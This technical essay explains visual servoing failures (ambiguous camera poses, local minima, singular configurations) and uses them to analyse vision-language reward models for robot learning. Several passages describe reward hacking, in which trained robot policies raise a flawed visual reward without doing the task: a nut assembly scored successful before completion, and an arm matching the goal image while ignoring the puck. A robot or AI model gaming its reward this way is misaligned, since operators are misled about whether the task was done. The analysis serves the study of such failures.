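# Perceptual proxies in vision-language reward models, analyzed through visual servoing failures

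## How camera images steer a robot, by servo control and by reward

Visual servoing uses camera measurements in a feedback loop to control a robot's motion. The controller compares the current image with the image the camera should capture at the goal, and moves the robot to reduce the difference. Roboticists have used this method for decades and have worked out much of the mathematics of when it fails. A visual reward model, which is a newer tool, takes camera images of a robot at work, usually with a written instruction, and returns a score. A training algorithm then changes the robot's behavior to raise that score. In both cases, the engineer cares about something in the world, such as whether a drawer is open, but the robot improves a number computed from images. This number is a perceptual proxy for the state of the world, and it can improve even when the state of the world does not.

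### A drawer in front of a camera

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to "open the middle drawer". The robot succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The simulator stores the position of every joint, so the researchers can read the opening directly and grade the robot by it. A reward computed from the true state is called a ground-truth reward. The reward model instead receives only eight frames, spread over 300 simulator steps, from a camera separate from the two that guide the robot. Another drawer, above the middle one, is already partly open.

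How much those frames reveal about 54 mm depends on where the camera is. In a coordinate system with its origin at the camera, Z points along the line of sight and X and Y point across it. *Visual Servoing*, a robotics handbook chapter by Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), gives the rule of perspective projection, by which a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at x = X/Z and y = Y/Z. Converting pixel positions to x and y requires a few constants of the camera, mainly its focal length and the pixel at the center of view, which engineers find by calibration.

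Dividing by Z loses information about distance. Suppose a drawer front 300 mm wide stands 1 m from a camera that faces it squarely. Pulling the drawer out by 54 mm brings the front to 946 mm from the camera, and its width in the image grows from 0.300 to 0.317. Each edge shifts by less than 0.009. For a camera at the side, also 1 m away, the front shifts by 0.054, about six times as far. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the shifts are about 5 pixels in the frontal view and 32 pixels in the side view. The frontal view is also ambiguous, because a closed drawer about 317 mm wide would give the same outline. Working out the distance from the outline requires knowing the drawer's true width.

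Other facts are missing from every camera view, such as how hard the gripper pulls. The images also don't determine which drawer the word "middle" refers to. Matching the word to a place in the image is a separate step, which can fail even when the image is perfect.

### Servo control

Reaching for the handle is a better first example of servoing than pulling it, because the standard derivation assumes a stationary target. The robot has to move its wrist-mounted camera to a particular pose in front of the handle. A pose is a position and an orientation, described by six numbers in total.

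The engineer first picks some features that software can find in the image, for instance the four corners of the handle's mounting plate. Each corner has two coordinates, so the features form a list of eight numbers, s. The same list at the goal pose is s*, which the engineer can record by placing the camera there once. The image error is the difference:

e = s − s*

To reduce e, the controller needs a model of how the features change as the camera moves. The camera's velocity v also has six components: three linear velocities v_x, v_y, v_z and three rotation rates ω_x, ω_y, ω_z about the same axes. The interaction matrix L relates v to the features' rate of change through ds/dt = Lv. Chaumette and colleagues derive L for a single point by differentiating x = X/Z and y = Y/Z with respect to time and substituting the point's motion relative to the camera. The resulting matrix has two rows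 and six columns.

| | v_x | v_y | v_z | ω_x | ω_y | ω_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −1/Z | 0 | x/Z | xy | −(1 + x²) | y |
| dy/dt | 0 | −1/Z | y/Z | 1 + y² | −xy | −x |

Each column gives the effect of one camera motion. Moving the camera right (v_x) makes the point drift left, more slowly if the point is distant, because of the 1/Z factor. Moving forward (v_z) pushes points outward from the center of the image. The three rotation columns contain no Z, so turning the camera shifts near and far points alike. The controller therefore needs an estimate of depth for the translations, but projection discards depth. Each point adds two rows, so controlling all six motions requires at least three points, and engineers usually use more.

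The control law now follows in two lines. Since s* is constant, the error changes as the features do, de/dt = Lv. Ask for every component of the error to die away exponentially, de/dt = −λe, and solve for the velocity:

v = −λL⁺e

Here λ is a positive number that sets the speed, and L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L. L⁺ converts a desired change in the features into the camera velocity that comes closest to producing it, in the least-squares sense. Four points give eight features, but the camera has only six independent motions, so it cannot always produce the desired change exactly.

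The exact L is never available, so real controllers use an approximation, and moderate mistakes in it do little harm. For sideways motion alone, with a point at Z = 0.5 m, an error e of 0.1 and λ = 1 per second, the law gives a speed of 0.05 m/s. A controller that wrongly assumes a depth of 1 m moves at 0.1 m/s, so the error shrinks at twice the intended rate. It still goes to zero at the right place, because measuring e doesn't involve the depth.

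When the camera has to move far, its path depends more on how the controller computes L. Chaumette and colleagues simulated a camera centering a square in its view from a distant, strongly rotated starting pose, with no noise or modeling errors. When the controller recomputed L continuously, the corners followed nearly straight lines in the image, but the camera started with large velocities and took a path far from straight. When the controller kept the value of L at the goal, which requires only the depths there, the camera arrived after about 30 steps of poor motion in both image and space. Averaging the two matrices gave smooth paths in both. All three runs reduced the same error and ended at the goal, so a falling image error does little to determine the path the robot takes.

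Everything so far is image-based servoing, in which s consists of quantities measured in the image. In pose-based servoing, software first estimates the camera's pose from the image. The error is then the difference between that pose and the goal pose, expressed as a translation t and a rotation by an angle θ about an axis u. In one version, the camera turns at a rate of −λθu and moves straight toward the goal position at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. *Visual Servo Control Part I* (Chaumette and Hutchinson, 2006) describes pose-based servoing under its older name, position-based servoing.

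With a perfect pose estimate, the camera travels in a straight line through space, but the corners follow curved paths in the image and, from some starting poses, leave the field of view. Estimating the pose requires the camera's calibration constants and a three-dimensional model of the object. For the drawer, an engineer would need the dimensions of the handle plate, whereas image-based servoing needs only a reference view.

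Errors also affect the two methods differently. In image-based servoing, a wrong depth bends the path or speeds up the motion. In pose-based servoing, a wrong calibration constant or a mislocated corner makes the error e itself wrong, so the controller may drive e to zero at a pose that is off by as much as the estimate. Chaumette and colleagues warn that small errors in the positions of image points can produce pose errors large enough to hurt both accuracy and stability. They can prove that pose-based servoing converges from almost any starting pose, but only under what they call the "strong hypothesis" that the pose parameters are perfect.

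### Reward in place of an error

Reinforcement learning does not need the interaction matrix. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) describe the usual formal setting in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The robot receives an observation of the world's current state, such as an image. It then chooses an action using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. The world moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The return of a run is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting slightly less. The algorithm tries the policy many times and adjusts it to increase the expected return. Nobody has to specify how actions affect the reward, because the trials supply that information, but the algorithm needs many trials. A single training run by Luo and colleagues used 5,040 attempts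 at the drawer.

Somebody still has to supply the reward. This is easy in a simulator. For example, one of the ground-truth rewards in *CriticHack* is proportional to how far the drawer has opened, up to 54 mm. A real kitchen drawer has no sensor to measure that distance, and writing a separate reward by hand for every task is slow. Cameras are cheap and work for many tasks, so researchers have turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text or scores. Researchers have used VLMs as rewards in three main ways.

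An early design rewards similarity between image and text. Rocamonde and colleagues built it from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. One network turns an image into a long vector, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs toward the same direction. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current camera image and the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". An optional refinement adds a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and reduces the parts of the image vector unrelated to the difference between the two sentences.

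A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a success rate of 100%, including kneeling and the splits. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms never succeeded. These percentages are rough because one of the authors judged the videos. Success also depended on how the scene looked. In a comparison on the humanoid, it was 36% with the simulator's original look, 91% with different textures, and 100% with different textures and a different camera angle. The robot's physics stayed the same, but the change in appearance affected the score, and the quality of the learned behavior changed with it.

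A researcher can give an off-the-shelf VLM the instruction and the images so far, then ask whether the task succeeded, with the answer in a fixed format. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) does this with a generic prompt for a yes-or-no reward. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. TOPReward scores a trajectory by the likelihood the VLM gives the word "true" when asked whether the trajectory completes the task. GVL shuffles the frames before prompting the VLM for the progress in each one, so that the VLM cannot simply give higher values to later frames in the sequence it sees.

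*From Demonstrations to Rewards* shows the problem with simply asking a VLM whether a task succeeded. In its nut-assembly example, the VLM labeled the task successful before the assembly was complete. Such errors are false positives, failed executions that the reward model scores as successes. A policy trained on these labels collected more and more reward but never solved the task. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not achieve the intended task. It requires no intent to cheat, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scored well, including behavior that scored well by mistake.

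**Training a VLM to score robots.** The remaining approach is to train a VLM on many robot recordings with known outcomes until it scores them accurately. RoboReward, for example, grades an execution from 1 to 5. Robometer, which most of the drawer experiments use, returns finer-grained scores.

### Robometer, from frames to score

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an existing VLM with about four billion parameters, on just over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Many of the recordings show failures.

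The input is an instruction and eight frames. The VLM converts each frame into a series of tokens, the units its network processes in sequence. After each frame, the researchers insert a progress token that has no content of its own. The network learns to use this token to gather the information needed for the score. The network is causal, meaning each token can use only what comes before it. The third progress token can therefore use only the instruction and the first three frames, which suits a robot that needs a reward before its attempt is over.

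During training, the model receives two recordings of eight frames each, followed by a single preference token that can use information from both. The recordings are the same length so that the model cannot use length as a clue to quality. The second recording has no progress tokens, because they would have access to the first recording and their scores would then depend on both videos.

Small networks then turn these tokens into three outputs:

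- *Progress*, for each frame of the first recording. The output is a probability for each of ten steps between 0 and 1, and the score is their average weighted by probability.
- *Success*, also for each frame, as the probability that the task is complete.
- *Preference*, once per pair, as the probability that the first recording carries out the instruction better than the second.

Training minimizes the unweighted sum of three losses, one for each output. For an expert demonstration with T frames, the progress target at frame t is p_t = t/T, so it measures only elapsed time. If an expert spends the first half of a recording reaching for the handle, the target at the midpoint is 0.5 even though the drawer is still shut and the simulator's measure of opening would be 0. This is a reasonable choice, since reaching is part of the task and the labels can be computed from frame numbers, but it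 ties the score to how far along a typical success would look rather than to any distance in millimeters.

The success target is 0 before completion and 1 afterward. Operators often leave the camera running after they finish, so the researchers looked at ten recordings from each data source, marked where the task ended, and treated later frames as complete. They excluded the frames just before completion, which are hard to judge by eye, from the success loss.

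Elapsed time can't be used to label progress in failed attempts, because there is no clear correct value for, say, the fifth frame of a recording in which the robot drops a cup. Comparison avoids this problem because it only requires knowing that the expert did better than the robot that dropped the cup. Some pairs contain two attempts at the same instruction with different outcomes. Others match a recording with one made for a different instruction. For the rest, the researchers play part of an expert recording backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and mark that version as the worse one, with falling progress targets.

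Much of the model's ability to rank attempts appears to come from training on comparisons. Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on new recordings from three institutions and measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Progress training alone gave 0.31. Adding preference comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. GVL reached 0.19 and TOPReward 0.13. Their other main measure, the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. A program that ignored the images and counted frames would get a perfect mark on this measure, so high values are weak evidence that a model can recognize a failure.

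Users can turn these outputs into a reward in different ways. In their own experiments on a real robot, Liang and colleagues subtract one point per step, add the progress score, and end the attempt as a success once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues mostly use a simpler reward, given once at the end, which is the success probability at the last of the eight frames. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model, which works from images, has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability and may miss failures caused by either until they become visible.

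### State to image, image to score

None of these works compares servoing with learned rewards, but their formulas have a similar structure. Rocamonde and colleagues write the reward of a state as VLM(l, ψ(state), c), where ψ maps the state of the world to a camera image, l is the task description and c is optional context. Image-based servoing also goes from state to image to score. The camera's pose determines the image through projection, and the image determines the score, which is the size of s − s* and is best at zero. Pose-based servoing follows the same steps, since it computes its pose estimate from the image. In each case the robot improves the final number and has no separate access to the state.

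In both servo control and reward, two states that produce the same image receive exactly the same score, even with a better feature detector or a larger VLM. Robometer scores whole sets of frames, so two attempts at the drawer that match in all eight frames get identical scores, whatever happened in the 40-odd simulator steps between consecutive frames.

The second stage also merges states, but here servoing and VLM rewards correspond only partially. In servoing, it is easy to specify which states are merged. Four corner points leave out everything else in the image, including which drawer they belong to, so a tracker that locks onto the upper handle will bring the error to zero in front of the wrong drawer. A trained VLM also gives many different images nearly the same score, but no one has a formula that identifies them. Its goal is a sentence instead of s*, and the model has to work out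 by itself what the sentence refers to in the image.

The two methods also optimize differently. A servo controller reduces its error while the robot moves, following a direction computed from L, so an engineer can use L to work out where that direction will be wrong. Reinforcement learning uses the score over thousands of training attempts, and the finished policy then runs without it. By then, training has built any mistake in the score into the policy's behavior. Servoing theory can therefore show which kinds of ambiguity to look for in a visual reward, but it can't predict which ones the policy will learn to exploit. Finding that out requires a measurement that isn't used in the score, such as the drawer's joint position in the simulator.

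## Wrong camera poses that match the goal image

Servoing can leave the camera at the wrong pose in two ways. Sometimes the image matches the goal image exactly even though the pose is wrong, so the image error e is zero and the controller stops. In other cases the controller stops while e is still above zero, because no small camera motion would reduce it. An engineer can detect the second failure by checking the remaining error, but this check can't detect the first because e is zero.

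### Three points and four poses

Suppose an engineer sticks three dots on a drawer front, at the corners of a triangle with 100 mm sides, and wants the camera squarely in front of them, 200 mm from each dot. The dots have six image coordinates, as many as the camera has degrees of freedom, but Chaumette and colleagues point out that when the features are three points, the error e is zero at four distinct camera poses. A zero error therefore doesn't show which of the four the camera has reached.

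Some geometry shows where the four poses come from. Each dot's position in the image fixes a line of sight, but not how far along that line the dot lies. Call the three distances r₁, r₂ and r₃. Because the dots are 100 mm apart, the law of cosines requires, for each pair,

r_i² + r_j² − 2 r_i r_j cos α = 100²

where α is the angle between the two lines of sight. At the goal pose all three distances are 200 mm, which makes cos α equal to 0.875 for every pair. Now keep the image, and therefore the angles, and look for other distances. Two dots at 200 mm and the third at 150 mm also fit, since 200² + 150² − 2 × 200 × 150 × 0.875 = 10,000. Any of the three dots can be the near one, which gives three wrong poses besides the right one. There are no others. Three quadratic equations have at most eight isolated solutions, and these come in pairs with opposite signs, so at most four put all the dots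 in front of the camera.

At each wrong pose, the camera is about 112 mm from its goal position and turned by about 34 degrees, yet every dot appears on the correct pixel. The control law also works normally near all four poses, so the camera settles at whichever one its path leads to. Starting close to the goal helps, but Chaumette's 2007 book chapter, also titled *Visual Servoing*, describes determining how close the camera must start as a difficult problem.

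A fourth dot in the middle of the triangle distinguishes the correct pose from the wrong ones. With a focal length of 600 pixels, it would appear about 16 pixels from its goal position at any of the wrong poses. Four points in a plane, no three of them in line, fit only one pose in theory, but a flat object can look almost the same from two very different places. For example, suppose two cameras are aimed at the center of a square plate with 100 mm sides from 1 m away, one 30 degrees to the right of straight on and the other 30 degrees to the left. The cameras are 1 m apart, but both see the plate narrowed by the same amount, and the only difference is which side looks slightly taller because it is nearer. At the same focal length, each corner differs by about 2 pixels between the two images. From 200 mm away, the difference would be about 50 pixels. The problem disappears if the goal is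 to face the plate straight on, because the left and right views merge into one.

### Stopping with error left over

With four points, L⁺ maps eight error components to six velocity components, so some nonzero errors must produce zero velocity. These errors make up the null space of L⁺.

For example, a camera that can only slide sideways might see two dots at the same depth. In the current image, the left dot is 0.1 too far left and the right dot is 0.1 too far right. Sliding in either direction moves one dot closer to its target and the other away by the same amount, so the least-squares velocity is zero and the error stays. The camera would have to back up to correct the error, which it can't do. A camera with all six motions can reach the goal, but it may get stuck on the way in a similar balance, where every small motion that improves some coordinates makes others worse.

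When the control law uses the current interaction matrix L, L⁺e is zero exactly when Lᵀe is zero. Since Lᵀe is the gradient of half the squared error with respect to camera motion, the controller stops wherever the squared error is locally flat. It can therefore stop at a local minimum, where every nearby pose has a larger error, even if the goal pose farther away has zero error.

Chaumette and colleagues simulated a run in which the error leveled off slightly above zero with the camera far from its goal pose. Before that, someone watching the run would have expected success, because all eight components of the error shrank exponentially at the same rate and the points moved in straight lines across the image.

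*Determination of All Stable and Unstable Equilibria for Image-Point-Based Visual Servoing* (Colotti, García Fontán and colleagues, 2024) traces an early example to *Potential Problems of Stability and Convergence in Image-Based and Position-Based Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, 1998). Chaumette chose one of two near-identical views of a tilted flat object as the goal and started the camera near the other. The camera went to the nearby wrong pose, where the error was small but not zero.

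A different choice of interaction matrix doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Analysis of Classical and New Visual Servoing Control Laws*, Marey and Chaumette (2008) simulated a camera 1 m from a square. The goal view was tilted, and the camera started at roughly the opposite tilt. Recomputing the matrix continuously led to a local minimum. So did averaging the current and goal matrices, the choice that gave the smoothest path in the handbook chapter's example. With the goal matrix alone, the camera stood still, then drifted away until it reached the plane of the square. A weighted mixture reached the goal only when the goal matrix had a weight between 0.515 and 0.569, and the researchers had no rule for choosing that weight in advance.

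They also tried to remove the problem by redefining the error as L*⁺(s − s*), where L* is the interaction matrix at the goal. This error has six components, as many as the camera has degrees of freedom, and the control law makes it fall exponentially to zero from any start, provided the matrix it inverts stays invertible. In one test, the camera started 0.4 m from a square, strongly rotated, and had to face it from 0.5 m. The new error fell to zero as planned, but the camera ended up at a pose where the square's four corners lay on a line in the image. The three older control laws all reached the goal from the same start. At the wrong pose, the eight image coordinates still differed from their goal values, but the six-component error computed from them was zero.

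### Why the guarantee is only local

A proof that the camera reaches its goal from any start usually relies on a quantity that always shrinks. The obvious candidate is half the squared image error, ½‖e‖². Under the control law it changes at the rate

−λ eᵀ L L̂⁺ e

where L̂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse that the controller actually uses, with whatever approximations it contains. If LL̂⁺ is positive definite, this rate is negative for every nonzero e, and the error keeps shrinking until it reaches zero.

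With three points, L and L̂⁺ are both six by six, and the condition can hold. With four points, LL̂⁺ is eight by eight, but its rank is at most six because every correction is made through six camera velocities. The rate is therefore zero for some nonzero errors, and the proof no longer works. With three points, the error can reach zero at a wrong pose. Adding a fourth generally prevents this, but the camera may then never reach the right pose.

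Near the goal, a weaker argument still works. Chaumette and colleagues replace e with e′ = L̂⁺e, which has six components. Its behavior there depends on L̂⁺L, a six-by-six matrix that is positive definite if the approximations are reasonable. They then rule out other stopping points very close to the goal, because from any pose there, some camera velocity leads to the goal, and the feature changes it causes cannot lie in the null space of L̂⁺.

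This establishes local asymptotic stability, meaning the camera converges to the goal from every starting pose close enough to it. Global asymptotic stability would require convergence from every starting pose, which the local minima prevent. Chaumette and colleagues say the region of guaranteed convergence is surprisingly large in practice, but nobody knows how to determine its size.

### Finding every stopping point

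Simulations can find local minima by chance, but they can't rule out others. Listing all of them was an open problem for more than 25 years, until Colotti and colleagues solved it for several standard cases by restating it as an algebra problem.

The researchers looked for equilibria, the poses at which the commanded velocity is zero. The condition Lᵀe = 0 gives six equations. With the camera's pose as the unknown, four points lead to polynomials of degree 12 or more, which are too complicated for current solvers that are guaranteed to find every solution. They instead used each point's two image coordinates and depth as unknowns, 12 in all. Some of the equations divide by depth, so they multiplied those by the depths to get polynomials.

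But twelve freely chosen numbers may not describe the real object. To exclude impossible solutions, the researchers added six equations that keep each pair of points at its known distance, much like the equations for the three dots on the drawer. One more equation excludes mirror images of the object. This makes 13 equations of degree five or lower. The researchers used Gröbner bases, a method from computer algebra, to rewrite them as an equivalent system from which software can extract every solution. They kept the real-valued solutions with all points in front of the camera and reconstructed the pose for each. The computation took 13 minutes for a centered square and almost 35 hours for the slowest case.

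They then checked what happens after a small displacement from each equilibrium. At a stable equilibrium, the camera comes back from a displacement in any direction. At a saddle, it comes back from some directions and moves away in others. They found no equilibria of any other type. For a controller that always uses the exact current L, the counts were:

| Four points | Goal view | Stable equilibria | Saddles |
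|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, not in one plane | Facing one side of the solid they form (case 1a) | 2 | 2 |
| The same points | Arbitrary (case 1b) | 2 | 2 |
| Arbitrary, in one plane | Tilted (case 2a) | 2 | 2 |
| The same points | Parallel to the plane (case 2b) | 1 | 1 |
| Rectangle | Centered and parallel | 1 | 1 |
| Square | Centered and parallel | 1 | 0 |

One stable equilibrium is always the goal, so a count of two means there is exactly one local minimum. The planar results fit the example of the plate, where a tilted view looks nearly identical to another view but a straight-on view doesn't. Colotti and colleagues suspect that this holds for planar objects in general but have not proved it. The local minima for non-planar points are harder to explain because the geometry of a tilted plate doesn't apply to them.

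The boundary between starts that lead to the goal and starts that lead to the local minimum runs through the saddles. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations from poses within 1 cm and 0.5 degrees of each saddle. In the three cases with a local minimum, between 49% and 52% reached the goal and the rest went to the local minimum. In case 2b, which has no local minimum, all reached the goal. The even split shows that a difference of less than a centimeter can decide the outcome, but it doesn't estimate how often servoing fails, because the researchers deliberately started on the boundary. On a real robot, repeated runs from nominally the same pose near a saddle of case 2a also split between the two stable poses.

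Measurement noise doesn't free a camera that has settled at the wrong pose. For case 1a, 1,000 runs started in a wider region around each saddle, with added errors of up to about 5 pixels in the image coordinates and 5 cm in the depths. Every run ended near one of the two stable poses and stayed there. For one saddle, 57% of runs reached the goal, and for the other, 41% did. With errors only in the depths, cameras that headed for the goal still reached it exactly, which is consistent with e being measured without depth.

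In case 1a, the images at the goal and at the local minimum look very similar, so little error remains. A check on the final error would need accurate measurements to catch the wrong pose. In case 1b, which has the same four points but a different goal view, the two images are clearly different, which surprised the researchers. The same check would easily catch the wrong pose there.

A centered square has only one equilibrium, but a camera that starts upside down relative to the goal view never reaches it and backs away forever. Rectangles also have a saddle. The researchers derived its distance from the plane of the points, Z_d(1 + k²)/|1 − k²|, where Z_d is the distance at the goal and k is the ratio of the sides. With a goal distance of 0.3 m, the saddle is about 0.9 m away for k = 5/7 and about 21 m away for k = 69/70. For a square, it is at infinity.

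Using the goal matrix throughout gave a single stable equilibrium in every case tested, including cases with five points. But some runs failed because the simulated camera came so close to the object that the depth of a point fell to zero. A controller with a single stable equilibrium can therefore still be unsafe, since the camera can fail without reaching it.

### False positives and local optima

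The same ambiguity as in the three-dot example arises in visual rewards when a failed attempt matches a successful one in every frame. Both attempts get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Thresholds also fail when the frames differ but the reward model scores them wrongly, though this case is only partly analogous to the dots. Suppose a failed attempt at the drawer gets a success probability of 0.90 and a genuine success gets 0.85. A threshold of 0.6 accepts both, and raising it rejects the genuine success before the failed attempt.

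The six-component error in Marey and Chaumette's controller reached zero at a pose that the raw image coordinates showed to be wrong. A reward model compresses far more, reducing eight whole frames to one number, so it may give a high score even when the frames visibly show failure. A servo engineer can recover the error lost in compression by computing s − s*, but a VLM reward has no s* to compare against.

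A local minimum in servoing resembles a policy that has stopped improving at a mediocre reward, where small changes to its behavior only lower the score. In both cases, comparing the value reached with the value expected can reveal the problem. But the resemblance is only suggestive. The camera gets stuck because it has more measurements to satisfy than ways to move. A policy may have millions of adjustable parameters and stop improving for unrelated reasons, such as never having happened to pull the handle during training. Random variation in its actions may also help it start improving again, whereas the noise in Colotti and colleagues' simulations did not free the camera from the minimum.

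The value that indicates success is also less certain for a reward. In servoing, the error at the goal is zero, up to measurement noise, because the engineer defined it that way. Success at the drawer task has no fixed score, so a final reward of 0.8 could mean either that the policy is stuck or that it has finished the task.

Noise also makes the two failures harder to tell apart. The two views of the plate from 1 m differed by about 2 pixels per corner, less than the 5-pixel errors in the noisiest simulations. With errors that large, an engineer could not tell a camera stuck at the wrong view from one that had reached the goal. The spread in a reward model's scores for genuine successes has the same effect, and any failure that scores within that spread will pass as a success.

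## Singular configurations and misleading reductions in image error

The upside-down camera backs away from a square forever, even though its image error falls the whole time. The explanation for this failure starts with camera motions that barely change the image.

### Motions that barely change the image

With enough points, the interaction matrix L usually has rank 6, so every camera motion changes the features. At a singular configuration the rank is lower, and Lv = 0 for at least one camera motion v, which leaves the features unchanged to first order. A larger movement does change the image, but halving the movement cuts that change to about a quarter or less.

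The choice of features can create a singular configuration at the very pose an engineer wants the camera to reach. Chaumette's 2007 chapter describes servoing with six features that describe how the goal image of a flat object has to shift, turn, stretch and shear to become the current one. When the object is parallel to the image plane, the rank of L drops from six to four. The two missing motions are sideways and vertical orbits around the object. An orbit of 5 degrees narrows the object's outline by only 0.4%, and one of 10 degrees narrows it by 1.5%. These features therefore provide almost no information about small tilts when a camera should face a drawer front squarely. Corner coordinates work better because they also register that the nearer side of the drawer looks taller.

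With three points, the singular poses form a surface. L loses rank whenever the center of the camera's lens lies on the circular cylinder that passes through all three points and has its axis perpendicular to their plane. It also loses rank when the points line up in the image. For the three dots on the drawer front, 100 mm apart, the cylinder has a radius of 58 mm. The correct pose lies on the cylinder's axis, and the three wrong poses that give the same image lie 101 mm from the axis, so a camera at a wrong pose can't reach the correct one without crossing the singular surface.

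Near a singular configuration, the control law v = −λL⁺e can produce very high speeds. L⁺ works like division, so if a motion has only a weak effect on the features, correcting an error with it takes a lot of motion. Suppose the corners of a square with 100 mm sides all appear 0.001 too close to the center of the image, which is about 0.6 pixels with a focal length of 600 pixels. With λ = 1 per second, the law moves the camera forward at 14 mm/s when the square is 1 m away and at 1.4 m/s when it is 10 m away. An error of 0.6 pixels could easily be measurement noise, and at 10 m the robot would lurch in response to it.

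Engineers summarize this risk with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest change in the image features that L predicts for camera motions of equal size. In their run with a continuously recomputed L, Chaumette and colleagues took the large initial velocities as a sign of a high condition number.

### Turning the camera by 180 degrees

Put a camera 1 m from the same square, facing its center, and let the goal be the same pose turned by 180 degrees about the optical axis, the line straight out through the lens. Every corner's image coordinates are now the negatives of their goal values, so s = −s* and the error is

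e = s − s* = 2s

At each corner, this error points outward from the center of the image. The third column of L, which gives the effect of moving forward, is s/Z and points the same way. L⁺e is therefore a forward velocity of 2Z with every other component zero. The control law reverses its sign, so the camera backs away at a speed of 2λZ without rotating. The column for turning about the optical axis has entries (y, −x) for each corner, at right angles to the error, so a small turn does not reduce the error to first order.

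The speed of 2λZ applies only at the first instant. By the time the camera is at a distance D, having started at Z, its speed is λD(1 + D/Z). With λ = 0.1 per second, the retreat goes as follows:

| Time | Distance from the square | Backward speed | Image error compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 m | 0.2 m/s | 100% |
| 2.9 s | 2 m | 0.6 m/s | 75% |
| 5.1 s | 5 m | 3 m/s | 60% |
| 6.0 s | 10 m | 11 m/s | 55% |
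| 6.9 s | infinite | infinite | 50% |

The size of the error falls from 2‖s*‖ toward ‖s*‖ because the corners converge on the center of the image, leaving only the distance from there to their goal positions. Every component of e decays exponentially at the rate λ, so a plot of the error would look normal for the first six seconds, even though the camera's orientation stays wrong by 180 degrees.

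The camera's retreat ends in a singular configuration. From far enough away, the square looks like a dot, and neither moving the camera nor turning it about the optical axis changes the image much. Hutchinson calls this end point "the singularity at infinity" and the whole problem the "Chaumette Conundrum", after the researcher who presented it at a workshop in the 1990s. A real robot arm would reach its joint limits before getting that far.

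Smaller rotations cause a milder form of the same problem. If the camera has to turn by an angle θ, it initially backs away at λZ(1 − cos θ) while turning at λ sin θ. The backward speed is 0.015λZ for a 10-degree turn and λZ for a 90-degree turn. The corners move in straight lines to their goals, cutting across the circle on which they start. Halfway along, their distance from the center is cos(θ/2) times its starting value, so the camera's distance has to be 1/cos(θ/2) times its starting value. The camera backs away to 1.15 times its starting distance for a 60-degree turn, 2 times for 120 degrees, and 5.8 times for 160 degrees, before coming back.

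The formula agrees well with simulations by Gans, Hutchinson and Corke (2003) in *Performance Tests for Visual Servo Control Systems, with Application to Partitioned Approaches*. Their camera started 1.4 m from a square with 100 mm sides and had to turn between 30 and 210 degrees. They stopped a run if the camera got more than 10 m from its goal position. By the formula, this should happen at about 166 degrees, and in the simulations it happened at about 165. Below about 160 degrees, image-based servoing brought the image error to zero even with noise in the measured points. The image error alone would not have shown the long detours in these successful runs, but Gans and colleagues also recorded the camera's distance from its goal. Corke and Hutchinson write in *A new partitioned approach to image-based visual servo control* that the resulting paths are "desirable in the image" but can look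 contorted in space.

Other choices of matrix don't solve the 180-degree case. If the controller uses the value of L at the goal, the third column has the opposite sign, so the camera moves forward at 2λZ and the error grows as it approaches the square. Averaging the two matrices cancels both the forward column and the turning column, and the camera stands still. Changing the features helps. When Chaumette and colleagues describe each corner by its distance from the center of the image and its angle around the center, the camera only rotates. The distance and angle are computed from the same x and y as before, so the image already contained enough information, and the retreat came from measuring error along straight lines in x and y.

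### Distance to a goal image as a reward

A robot can learn from a picture of the desired result in much the same way. A network φ converts the current image I and the goal image I_g into vectors of learned features, and the reward is the negative squared distance between them:

r = −‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖²

This is the error of image-based servoing with s = φ(I) and s* = φ(I_g). Let q stand for the state of the scene, including the positions of the arm and the drawer. By the chain rule, the reward changes at the rate

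dr/dt = −2 (φ(I) − φ(I_g))ᵀ (∂φ/∂I) (∂I/∂q) (dq/dt)

The product (∂φ/∂I)(∂I/∂q) is the interaction matrix of the learned features. In a 2007 chapter, Chaumette writes a similar product for pose estimates, where the first factor describes how the estimate changes with the measured points, and notes that this factor is generally unknown. For a neural network, software can calculate it. The second factor is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how every pixel changes as the drawer slides.

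Roboticists faced this difficulty before deep learning. The chapter describes earlier controllers whose features were coefficients from a principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. Researchers had no formula for the interaction matrix of these coefficients, so they estimated it by moving the robot a little in each direction and measuring how the coefficients changed. This estimation works without a model, but it does not prove that the controller is stable.

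The product creates two problems for rewards. If sliding the drawer changes the image but hardly changes φ, the robot earns almost no reward for sliding it. If φ responds mainly to the arm, the robot earns most of its reward for moving the arm. Suppose that moving the arm from its starting position to its position in the goal image shifts the features by 10 units, and opening the drawer shifts them by 1 unit in an orthogonal direction. The squared distance at the start is 101. Moving the arm into place reduces it to 1, so the robot achieves 99% of the possible reduction with the drawer still shut. Opening the drawer without matching the arm would reduce the distance only to 100.

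The highest possible reward still requires both matching the arm's goal position and opening the drawer. But once a policy has matched the arm, only 1% of the reward is left to gain, and its reward may have to fall first because opening the drawer means temporarily moving the arm away from its goal position.

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, found this behavior in a simulated robot arm that had to push a puck around a table. They started from Skew-Fit, a method that uses a variational autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. The network has to rebuild everything in the picture, so the vector includes the arm's position. In two tasks with barriers on the table, the goal images showed the arm and the puck in different places. The policy moved the arm to its position in the goal image and neglected the puck.

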